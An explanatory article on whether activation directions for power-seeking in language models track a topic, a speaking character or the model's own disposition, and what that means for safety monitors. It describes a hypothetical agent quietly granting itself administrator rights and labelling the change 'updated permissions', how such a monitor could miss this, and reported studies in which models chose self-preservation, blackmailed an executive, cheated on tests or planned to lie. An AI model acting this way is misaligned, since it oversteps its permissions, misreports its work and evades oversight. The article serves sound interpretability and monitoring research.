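# Telling a language model's own dispositions from its concept of AI behavior in its activations

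## What is a power-seeking direction, and what might it be tracking?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time, computing millions of intermediate numbers as it does so. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that accompany particular kinds of output. A power-seeking direction is a pattern that separates text in which an AI system accepts or pursues more control from text in which the system declines it. Safety researchers care about such patterns because a developer could measure them while a model runs and might notice that the model is about to seize control of something.

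Whether this would work depends on what the pattern represents. A model needs some representation of power-seeking just to understand a news report about it, so a high reading could come from that understanding. It could also come from a role the model is playing, from what the conversation has implied about the next speaker, or from the model's lasting tendency to seek power. Researchers have run few of the relevant tests on power-seeking itself, and most of the evidence concerns other properties, such as preferences, truth, pain and deception.

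### From text to activations

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back. Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. These numbers are called the activations at a given layer and position. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

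Information travels only forward through the text, so the activation at a position depends on that token and the ones before it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that activations at positions before the user's message are therefore the same whatever the user writes.

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model, which will continue any document in whatever voice the document has. Post-training then uses example answers and ratings to give the network the habits of a helpful assistant. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, take post-training to make this Assistant the model's default persona, meaning the character whose speech the model produces when nobody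 asks for another. (Some researchers hold that the Assistant is itself just one more learned character.)

Some directions exist in a model before it is trained to be an assistant. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction for pain in 25 open-weight models. Eleven were base models, which have had no post-training, and in these the direction separated descriptions of pain from other text about as well as in the post-trained models. Training on ordinary text was apparently enough to produce it. If the same holds for power-seeking, a developer who finds a direction for it learns little about how post-training has changed the model's conduct.

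A language model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens. The chat template adds markers that label each message as a system message (the developer's standing instructions), a user's turn or an assistant's turn. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in each of these roles, so the three inputs differed only in how the template marked the message. When the user has finished, the template adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. This is the reply position, where the model is about to answer. The activations there can draw on the whole conversation and also have to prepare the first word of the answer, so the same vector may carry traces of the topic under discussion, the character about to speak and the act about to follow.

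### Making a direction

The commonest recipe is the difference in means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied it to multiple-choice questions about traits such as survival instinct and corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct or change it. A power-seeking version would start from a question like this one:

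> Would you accept more control over the company's servers?
> (A) Yes, I could achieve more with it.
> (B) No, that decision belongs to the people who run the company.

The researcher makes two copies of the question and ends one with "A" and the other with "B". The model has chosen neither answer; the researcher has supplied both. Each copy goes through the network, and the researcher saves the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. After repeating this for $N$ questions, with the accepting answer sometimes under A and sometimes under B, the researcher averages the differences:

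$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the activation for the accepting answer to question $i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the activation for the declining one. Dividing $v$ by its own length gives a vector $\hat{v}$ of length 1, which is the direction. To score a new text, the researcher takes its activation $a$ at the same layer, subtracts the midpoint $m$ between the two averages, and multiplies the result with $\hat{v}$ number by number, adding up the products:

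$$\text{score} = \hat{v} \cdot (a - m)$$

A small example shows the arithmetic of this step, the projection. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that accepting answers averaged (5, 2) and declining answers averaged (2, −2). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Measured from the midpoint, (3.5, 0), accepting answers score 2.5 on average and declining answers score −2.5. A new text with activation (4.5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so it scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. That score puts the text well on the accepting side, but it can't be used to tell why the text falls there.

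Panickssery and colleagues reasoned that because the two copies differ only in the answer, the subtraction cancels everything else and isolates the behavior. The letters A and B always produce different activations, as any two tokens would, but they also found that activations began to group by behavior only about a third of the way through the layers. For refusals in Llama 2 7B Chat, this grouping emerged abruptly at layer 10.

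Other researchers vary nearly every step. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, have the model write full responses under opposing persona instructions and average the activations over all the tokens of each response. Tagliabue and colleagues use descriptive sentences instead of questions, and subtract the average of several kinds of control sentence. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares seven ways of prompting for the same behaviors. The resulting vectors point in different directions but influence the model about equally well. A model therefore has many candidates for "the" power-seeking direction, and each depends on the texts used to compute it.

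Power-seeking was among the first traits researchers applied the recipe to. In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Turner listed a power-seeking vector for the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models, along with vectors for sycophancy, shutdown acceptance and four other tendencies. Adding or subtracting the vectors changed the models' free-form answers in the expected way, as judged by another language model. Turner cautioned in a footnote, which still applies, that calling something the corrigibility vector does not guarantee that it produces the kind of corrigibility its makers intended.

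### Probes, features, steering and AUC

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes $w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the activation vector and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the output matches known labels. The weights $w$ form a direction too. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to predict how strongly a model prefers one task over others, and its predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured preferences at about 0.87 in Google's Gemma-3-27B. But a probe is trained only to predict its labels, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) repeats a long-standing warning that it can rely on anything that correlates with them.

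Sparse autoencoders find directions without labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it. These names can be inaccurate. Tagliabue and colleagues examined features with names such as "pain and suffering" in three models and found that they often encoded something else.

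To steer a model with a direction, a researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model runs and observes how the output changes. On 50 new questions about survival instinct, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the self-preserving answer an average probability of 0.35. Panickssery and colleagues raised this to 0.63 by adding their survival vector and lowered it to 0.28 by subtracting it. Adding any large vector can disrupt a network, so careful studies compare the result with the effect of adding random vectors. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, rescaled the random vectors until they disrupted the model's next-token predictions as much as the vector under study did, which is a stricter control than matching their lengths.

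A direction that reads a property well may not be the one that changes it best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment, and the best probe differed from the best steering vector in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A direction's success as a probe is therefore weak evidence that it will steer well, and vice versa.

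Papers most often report how well a score separates two sets of texts as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random text from the first set scores higher than a random text from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On sentences held back from the fitting, the pain direction of Tagliabue and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 across the 25 models. They then applied the same method to static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and got 0.84 to 0.88. The embeddings did not reproduce other properties of the pain direction, so they think the direction holds more than vocabulary. Still, static embeddings have no dispositions, and their AUC came close to that of the models.

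### Four readings of a high score

Suppose a power-seeking direction sorts its own question-and-answer pairs perfectly, and some new text scores high on it. At least four things could explain the score.

On the subject reading, the direction tracks power-seeking as a topic in the text, regardless of who is seeking power. Directions that track topics certainly exist. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes making one for an ordinary word by prompting the model with "Tell me about" plus the word, saving the activation just before the reply, and subtracting the average for other words. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for a trait, and the activation even comes from the reply position, but the resulting direction represents an idea rather than a tendency.

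On the character reading, the score tracks how power-seeking the current speaker is. It would be high during a tyrant's monologue and fall when a modest servant answers, even though the topic is the same and the same network writes both parts.

On the position reading, the score depends on where in the conversation it is measured, and it rises when the text describes the next speaker as a power-seeker, whether or not the description is true. Tagliabue and colleagues faced a related problem with a pain direction. It scored higher when a user mistreated the model than when a user described their own suffering, but they took the activations where the model was about to reply, so the model was also the current speaker. They concede that this test alone cannot distinguish the model's own pain from the current speaker's.

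On the disposition reading, the score reflects how the model itself tends to act across situations, including those where the text doesn't mention or suggest power-seeking. People usually have this reading in mind when they hear of a power-seeking direction, and it requires the most evidence.

Three texts show the differences. In the first, a user pastes in a news story about a rogue AI that copied itself to other servers to avoid shutdown, and asks for a summary. In the second, a user asks the model to play a villainous computer that plots to rule a city, and the model does. In the third, a user asks the model, running as an agent with access to a company's systems, to repair a backup script. The model repairs it but also grants its own account permanent administrator rights, which the job did not require. Nobody mentions power, and the model's closing message lists the change as "updated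 permissions".

| Reading | News story about a rogue AI | Villain on request | Quiet grab of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | High | High | Low |
| Character | Low during the summary | High in the villain's lines | High only if the model represents the Assistant as a power-seeker |
| Position | Low, unless the story is about the model now replying | High before the first line | Low |
| Disposition | At the model's usual level | At the model's usual level | High |

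In the villain column, a model that plays villains whenever a user asks does have a disposition, which is a readiness to take on roles. That differs from a tendency to gather control when nobody has asked for it, and a score for the latter should not change merely because the user wanted a story. In the bottom row, a standing tendency might show up as a higher score on everything a model does, including answering cookery questions, rather than as a jump on particular texts. To detect it, researchers would have to compare different models, or one model before and after training, as well as comparing texts within a single model.

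The character and position readings give the same result for the villain, so we need another case to tell them apart. Suppose a user who has been getting help with a tax return suddenly writes, "You only ever wanted more control over us." The accusation describes the next speaker, so the score should rise if the position reading is right. If the character reading is right, the score should stay low, provided the model still represents the Assistant as the mild figure who had been explaining deductions.

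A power-seeking direction can track more than one thing. If the accepting and declining answers differ in both topic and the character they suggest, the average difference in their activations contains both components, and a new text's score adds the two together. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each contributes, which may vary with the layer or token position.

Research on self-preservation shows how easily the readings coincide. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a model has an assigned role, such as allocating medical resources, and faces a threat to its existence. Each scenario offers a safe choice that may lead to shutdown and a risky one that protects the AI but harms society. They made a self-preservation vector and projected the models' responses onto it. In all three models they examined this way, responses with the risky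 choice scored higher on average. They suggest that the vector could help detect such behavior, but they decline to claim that models really have a self-preserving personality.

That caution is justified, because every reading predicts the result. A response that picks the risky option is about survival, is spoken in a role that puts survival first, describes its speaker that way, and records a choice the model made. It is also unclear which behavior would count as the model's own tendency. Qwen3-8B, one of the three models, took the risky option in 8.2% of cases in the plain version of the test, and in 46.4% when the authors added a few sentences about the importance of completing its mission.

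Which reading is correct matters for monitoring. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) proposes that developers measure trait directions during conversations and step in when a model drifts toward a dangerous trait. Suppose that a monitor for power-seeking uses a direction that actually tracks power-seeking as a subject, and that out of a million conversations, two thousand involve robot uprisings in novels, films or the news, and one contains the quiet grab of access. The monitor would flag the two thousand and miss the one. A direction that tracks character or position would not flag the news summaries, but it would still flag role-play and could also miss the backup script.

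The subject-tracking monitor scores the quiet act like any other server maintenance, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag all server maintenance. The usual quality check would not have revealed this problem, because under all four readings the direction should have an AUC close to 1 on the questions and answers that produced it.

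## Why can the answers used to find a direction not show what it means?

Accepting and declining answers usually differ in both their topic and the character of the speaker. Properties that vary together like this are confounded, so nobody can tell from the data alone which of them a measurement has picked up. For example, Braun used prompts that asked for answers from "someone who actively seeks to maximize their power and influence" or from someone who values humility and shared control. Switching between these prompts changes the speaker's character, the vocabulary and the reasons given at once.

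### Two axes and four texts

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers for each text. The first measures how much the text is about AI systems gaining control, which is its subject. The second measures how inclined the speaker is to take control, which is a trait. Set both scales so that declining answers average (0, 0), and suppose that accepting answers average (2, 1). The difference in means is then (2, 1), and dividing it by its length, √5, gives the direction. A text at $(x, y)$ scores

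$$\frac{2x + y}{\sqrt{5}}$$

Accepting answers score 2.24 on average and declining answers score 0, so the natural threshold is the midpoint, 1.12. Subtracting the midpoint from every score, as in the earlier formula, would move the threshold to 0 without changing how any answer is classified. The last column of the table shows the results of scoring the same texts on the trait alone.

| Text | Subject and trait | Score on (2, 1)/√5, threshold 1.12 | Score on (0, 1), threshold 0.5 |
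|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting answer | (2, 1) | 2.24, flagged | 1, flagged |
| Declining answer | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| News story about a rogue AI | (2, 0) | 1.79, flagged | 0 |
| Quiet grab of access | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 1, flagged |

The news story's score comes entirely from its subject, and it is high enough to pass the first threshold. The quiet grab has as much of the trait as an accepting answer, but the trait counts half as much as the subject, so the quiet grab scores well below the threshold.

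A high AUC on the original kind of question would not reveal the error, since the subject alone separates those answers just as well. The remedy is to add texts in which the subject appears without the trait, such as news stories. These have the same subject value as accepting answers, so subtracting their average from that of the accepting answers gives (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1), which is the trait axis. But if the researcher pools equal numbers of stories and declining answers into one contrast group, the group's average is (1, 0) and the difference is (1, 1). On this direction the story lands exactly on the new threshold, 1.41, and the quiet grab still falls below it at 0.71. A linear probe trained on the three groups does better, because it can output 1 for accepting answers and 0 for the other two groups only by putting all its weight on the trait.

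Real activations have thousands of numbers and no labeled axes, so researchers can control only for the differences they have thought of. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a sentiment probe back to the features behind it. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active on positive and negative prompts, which suggests that it detects a kind of text rather than a sentiment. When examples differ in several ways, the direction tends to reflect the largest difference. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) compared ways of finding a direction for truth, several of them based on contrasting pairs, and most found the most salient feature instead of the one specified in the prompt.

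A direction also depends on the wording of the contrasting prompts used to find it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. He wrapped identical tasks in six framings that announced a test and six that read like ordinary use, then computed a direction for each of the 36 pairs of framings. Directions computed from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. With different framings, the similarity fell to 0.37. Only 27% of the variance among the directions was common to all the framings, and only that part could represent a general sense of being tested. A researcher who repeated the procedure with new tasks but the same framings would get almost the same direction and might wrongly conclude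 that it had captured the concept.

### One model on both sides of the subtraction

Even with perfect controls, the second axis in the example describes the speaker in the text. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) studied human personality traits by selecting features that separated high-trait from low-trait behavior within the same situations, so the situation could not explain the difference. The feature for agreeableness was active on expressions of empathy and compassion, and the selected features kept tracking their traits after the texts were rewritten in quite different words. The features seem to represent what the described behavior means. A disagreeable model would also need that representation to understand the texts.

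The model's own tendency drops out of the comparison because both answers pass through the same weights. These are the numbers that training has set, and they stay the same whatever the model reads. A formula from personality research makes the point precisely. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behavior as

$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

where $\tau$ is a stable level, $s(X)$ is the response to the situation $X$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Suppose a model's activations have the same form. Averaging over many questions removes most of the noise, and subtracting declining answers ($X^-$) from accepting ones ($X^+$) leaves

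$$\left(\tau + s(X^{+})\right) - \left(\tau + s(X^{-})\right) = s(X^{+}) - s(X^{-})$$

The subtraction cancels the stable level. Similarly, if you weigh someone in one coat and then in another, subtracting the two readings gives the difference in weight between the coats, whatever the person weighs.

The response $s$ is also specific to the model, and a power-hungry model may respond to these texts differently from a meek one. But a researcher with only one model has nothing to compare its response with. Both models could understand the questions, and both would yield a direction that sorts the answers, so finding one does not show which kind of model it came from. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) therefore goes too far when it takes the ease of steering power-seeking to suggest that such behaviors are "primitive" drives.

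Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, make a similar argument about studies that call language models anxious or addicted. They point out that unless an experimenter intervenes inside the network, everything that shapes a model's replies, apart from chance, is either in its weights or in its context, the text it is given. Starting a new conversation clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged. In one study they discuss, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading a traumatic story. Its weights had not changed, so the effect came from the story and would disappear in a new conversation.

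The same applies to power-seeking answers that a researcher has requested or supplied. Schulz and Scheuber also distinguish an ability, which is what a system can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. A model that convincingly plays a power-seeker on request has shown an ability. It may have learned to do this from the many descriptions of power-seekers in its training text. None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited ruled out this kind of explanation for the states they reported.

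To learn about a disposition, researchers need data in which it makes a difference. They can run the same texts through different models, but separately trained networks don't share coordinates, so they have to find a direction in each model and compare summary scores. Noël found that these scores can be nearly useless for this. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The ranking of the models changed with the framing, so adding test questions would barely have helped, but averaging over many framings would have.

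A better comparison is usually between checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model from different points in its training. This comes close to the baseline Schulz and Scheuber recommend, an identical copy that has not had the treatment. Experiments that fine-tune a model to behave badly and look for what changed make the same kind of comparison.

The remaining option is to let the model answer freely and sort the questions by how often it accepts. The labels will then differ between a meek model and a power-hungry one, whereas in the usual recipe the researcher decides which answers count as accepting and would attach the same labels for any model. The researcher has to compare different questions, because repeating one question gives the same text and activations up to the reply position, and only the random draw of the next token separates a yes from a no. But different questions also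 differ in subject, and those differences again need controls.

### Answers the model did not write

Many published directions come from text that the model under study did not write. For example, *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) built its vectors for corrigibility and survival instinct from 50 pairs of answers each, drawn from collections that other language models had generated. The model under study only receives such answers as input, even when the chat template presents them as its own.

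A model may represent text it reads differently from text it writes. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave a chat model conversations in which the assistant's turns were either its own or another model's, with the same formatting. The model's representations of quantities such as its uncertainty about the next token were nearly perpendicular between its own text and the other model's. Uncertainty is not a character trait, so the result may not extend to power-seeking. If it does, a direction computed from answers the model has read could fail on answers it writes, which are the ones a monitor has to judge.

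Supplied answers also introduce a confound. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the model represents how surprising the latest token was, given its own predictions. The accepting letter will be surprising on nearly every question given the predictions of a model that nearly always declines more control, so the difference in means will probably include some surprise. In a model that usually accepts, that component would point the other way. The disposition therefore affects the direction, but in a misleading way, because a high score in the model that declines would partly mean that the model would not have written the text.

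### What would happen and what is happening

A disposition is about what would happen under certain conditions, which may never arise. A glass can be fragile for a century without breaking. But an activation is an event in a network as it processes a particular text.

On the simplest analysis of dispositions, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two well-known counterexamples. A well-packed glass would survive a blow, although most people would still call it fragile. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates the sound and tears the dish apart. Language models have similar cases. Strict developer instructions can stop a model from gathering permissions it would otherwise gather, and a user's request for a villain can produce power-seeking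 talk from a model with no tendency to seek power.

One proposed repair says that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of possible situations, and that a larger proportion means a stronger disposition. This suits language models because researchers can run them thousands of times, but someone still has to decide which situations count. That decision can greatly change the measured strength of a disposition. Qwen3-8B, for example, made self-preserving choices far more often when Lu and colleagues stressed its mission. People's behavior also varies. *Personas Are Not People* cites an analysis of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74% of the variance in trait-related behavior lay within individuals rather than between them, though some of the within-person variance was measurement noise.

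Some philosophers think that wanting something is just having a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances, a view called dispositionalism that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out. If they are right, no single activation could be the desire, although it might be evidence of it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a compatible approach to belief. It tests whether attributing beliefs to a model predicts what the model does, and leaves open whether any particular pattern in the activations must underlie those beliefs.

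In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time and would be encoded in a network's activations, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive and would be encoded in its weights. He applies a related distinction to a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet and associated with sycophancy. He argues that a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it, because sycophancy seems more like a character trait than an idea. He allows that the model might instead have an explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the published results don't show whether it does.

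A model could learn to quietly give itself administrator rights because training rewarded it for finishing jobs, and jobs went more smoothly with those rights. It might then do this out of habit, without its concept of power being active, in which case even a perfect detector for that concept would find nothing.

A concept can also be active when the disposition is absent. Chalmers notes that the concepts of killing and of humans are active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An interpreter needs the whole proposition to tell these apart, and also needs the system's attitude to it, because a goal, a prediction and a supposition can share the same content. Probes have had some success with belief-like states, where researchers can check the labels against the facts. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals without independent information about what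 the goals are.

### Whether an intention needs a direction

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that every state of interest has a direction. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A spreadsheet cell represents a number explicitly, because you can point to where the number is. A bacterium acts as though it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but this results from many separate behaviors combined, and no part of the bacterium represents the goal. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it did better in a search through many continuations. This preference predicts the program's play, but the reason for it may not be stored anywhere in the program.

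This matters for deception, one of the abstractions Smith has in mind. To deceive someone strategically, a system must predict what the other party will believe and act on that prediction. A network might do this with one identifiable variable that a monitor could read. It might also combine several simpler capacities, each with its own representation, or use different mechanisms in different situations. In the most extreme case, deception might be a pattern in the behavior of the whole network, with no description much simpler than the network itself. Looking for a deception component would then be a category mistake, because no single part of the network would correspond to deception.

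The usual reply is that chat models have a direction that reliably accompanies refusal, so at least one state that people describe in terms of intentions has a usable counterpart in the activations. On this view, researchers can make progress on particular states without a general theory of how intentions relate to algorithms. Proponents of the original argument accept the example but object to assuming that every dangerous state has such a counterpart, and to safety plans that depend on that assumption. Researchers have meanwhile built deception probes, and only tests on new kinds of text can show what those probes detect.

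Refusal is a more limited precedent than it may seem. Smith observes that some variable presumably has to represent the choice a system makes, and that finding it reveals the decision but not the reasons. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that post-training largely constructs the refusal decision anew and that chat models represent it separately from their moral judgments. A refusal direction therefore indicates that a model is about to refuse a particular request. The model's disposition to refuse covers every request it would refuse, and researchers learn which those are by testing requests.

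A direction that indicated a decision to take unneeded permissions could be useful for a monitor, even if it revealed nothing about the model's wider tendencies. But in the backup script example, the model may only choose the next command, without ever deciding whether to take more control. Refusal is different because chat models face that decision constantly and developers train them to make it.

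## Do such features also respond to stories and facts about AI?

The simplest check for the subject reading is the third-person test, in which a researcher scores texts about AI systems other than the model. With a power-seeking direction, the researcher compares scores on fiction, news and essays about AI with scores on cases about the model itself, such as its own answers to offers of more control. With a pain direction, the researcher would compare "she is in pain" with "I am in pain".

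The stories need controls of their own. A story about a rogue AI differs from a chat answer in length and style, so its raw score means little. It is better to subtract the average score of similar stories about obedient AIs, and then to compare that gap with the gap between the model's own accepting and declining answers:

$$r = \frac{\text{score(rogue AI stories)} - \text{score(obedient AI stories)}}{\text{score(own accepting answers)} - \text{score(own declining answers)}}$$

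The direction responds to another system's power-seeking about as strongly as to the model's own if $r$ is close to 1, and barely responds to it if $r$ is close to 0. In the earlier example with two axes, $r$ would be 1.79/2.24, or 0.8, if stories about obedient AIs scored 0, as the declining answers did.

A high score on stories supports the subject reading, but the character reading also predicts a high score when a villainous computer is talking. An essay that discusses AI takeover without quoting anyone avoids this problem. Stories about ambitious humans can show whether the direction tracks power-seeking in general or only the familiar plot about machines.

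A low score on stories is evidence against the subject reading but not against the other three. It could also be an artifact, because a direction computed at answer letters may not work on prose, so the researcher should first find some prose that does raise the score.

If the direction scores high on both kinds of text, it may still affect the model's behavior, because a model could use the same representation of power-seeking to follow a plot and to choose its own next action. But since the direction also responds to stories, its activation alone doesn't show that the model is seeking power. Testing whether the direction affects behavior requires an intervention such as steering.

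Researchers have applied similar reasoning to introspection experiments in which they add a concept's vector to a model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a control in which the model instead judges whether a fictional model has had a thought injected. At many layers, the model reported an injection about as often as when the question was about itself, which makes its first-person reports less convincing as evidence of introspection.

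### What became active when Claude was asked about itself

In an early study of this kind, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. They asked the model questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?", and looked for the most active features. Many features are active in any chat, so they discarded those that also responded to a question about the weather.

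The remaining features included ones for androids and robots, for ghosts and souls, for being trapped or confined, for employees in service jobs, and for saying "I'm fine" without meaning it. Another was for AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity's existence.

The autoencoders' training text contained no chats in the format that Claude uses, so these features must have been useful for describing ordinary writing. In a sense, this was already half of the third-person test. The threat feature represents a subject that people write about, and it was also active when the model was asked about itself.

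Templeton and colleagues warn that this does not imply malicious goals. The model might use a feature for harmful AI to explain that it has been trained to be harmless, just as it might use features for emotions to say that it has none. This is plausible because their list also includes a feature for statements that machines lack consciousness and feelings.

The weather question is also a weak filter. It removes features that activate on any short question, but not those that activate on any question about feelings, regardless of who answers. The "I'm fine" feature, for example, would probably activate when one neighbor asks another "How are you doing?" A stricter filter would remove features that activate when a human character is asked the same questions, or when the questions are about another company's chatbot.

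*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) still cites the threat feature when arguing that a model may learn what an AI assistant is from discussions of misaligned AI. The feature is weak evidence for this claim because the model could equally be using it to produce a denial, though the claim may still be true.

Some features in the same dictionaries are closer to power-seeking, and the texts that activate them most often involve people. The feature for biding one's time and hiding one's strength responds to film dialogue about people waiting for revenge. The one for treacherous turns responds to passages about prosecutors who go back on a deal and internet platforms that introduce advertising once they dominate a market.

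Features like these can change what the model does. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for secrecy at five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. That value is far outside the feature's normal range, so the result shows what the feature can do rather than what it usually does. They similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

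### Emotion vectors from stories

Research on emotions provides better evidence that a representation found in stories can affect behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. They told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behavior, thoughts and dialogue. They asked for a mix of third- and first-person narration, although the paper describes the stories as third-person.

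They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar a_e$ is the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the vector is

$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar a_{e'}$$

Subtracting the average over all the emotions removes what the stories have in common, such as the story format. The researchers also collected emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions in which the model's activations on them varied most, and removed those directions from every $v_e$. This reduces the influence of differences unrelated to emotion.

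The vectors carried over to conversations with the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those expected in the reply, such as one from a user who had been fired after fifteen years. Scores at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with scores at the reply position (0.11). Scores in the Assistant's actual reply correlated at 0.87 with scores at the reply position and at 0.59 with scores at the end of the user's message. The sample is small, but it suggests that vectors computed from stories about other people can predict the emotional tone of the Assistant's upcoming reply.

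They also affected the model's behavior. In one test, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. The added vectors were only 5% as long as a typical activation at that layer, so this intervention was gentler than holding a feature at five times its maximum. The researchers had to use an earlier snapshot of the model because the final version recognized the test too well to ever blackmail anyone.

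Steering had a similar effect on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of cases with the "desperate" vector subtracted and about 70% with it added, at twice the strength used for blackmail. In one transcript, the steered model cheated with no visible desperation in its reasoning.

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the representations a model uses to simulate characters also help determine what it does, because it does its work by playing a character, the Assistant. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to calling these representations functional emotions, because they alter Claude's output without reorganizing attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. That objection is to the name and does not affect the steering results.

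This work shows that a direction derived from stories about other people can influence what a model does, though none of it involved a power-seeking direction.

### Whose emotion the vectors track

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked whether the model represents the Assistant's emotions in a special way. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, randomly assigning each an emotion. They then computed four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn they measured.

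| | Measured on the human's turns | Measured on the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker ones. The model therefore represents what the current speaker feels separately from what the other party feels, regardless of which of them is the Assistant. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the names with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

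The vectors from the original stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors. This is roughly what we would expect under the character reading, and it is not evidence for a representation reserved for the model itself. The researchers say they cannot rule out Assistant-specific representations that their methods missed. If power-seeking works the same way, a monitor would have to check whose turn it is before interpreting a score, because a user boasting about a plan to take over a company could score as high as a model carrying one out.

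A passing mention of someone who isn't speaking can also raise a score briefly. When a text said that one person was calm and another was not, and later referred back to the calm one, the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers.

The researchers had more difficulty finding a lasting mood. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. It chose the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest contained little recognizable emotion, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data. The story vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words.

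Even so, Sofroniew and colleagues found a lasting difference when they used the same vectors to compare Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, measuring at the reply position. Post-training raised the scores for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes on neutral questions correlated at 0.90 with the changes on emotionally charged ones, as one would expect from a standing tendency that doesn't depend on the topic.

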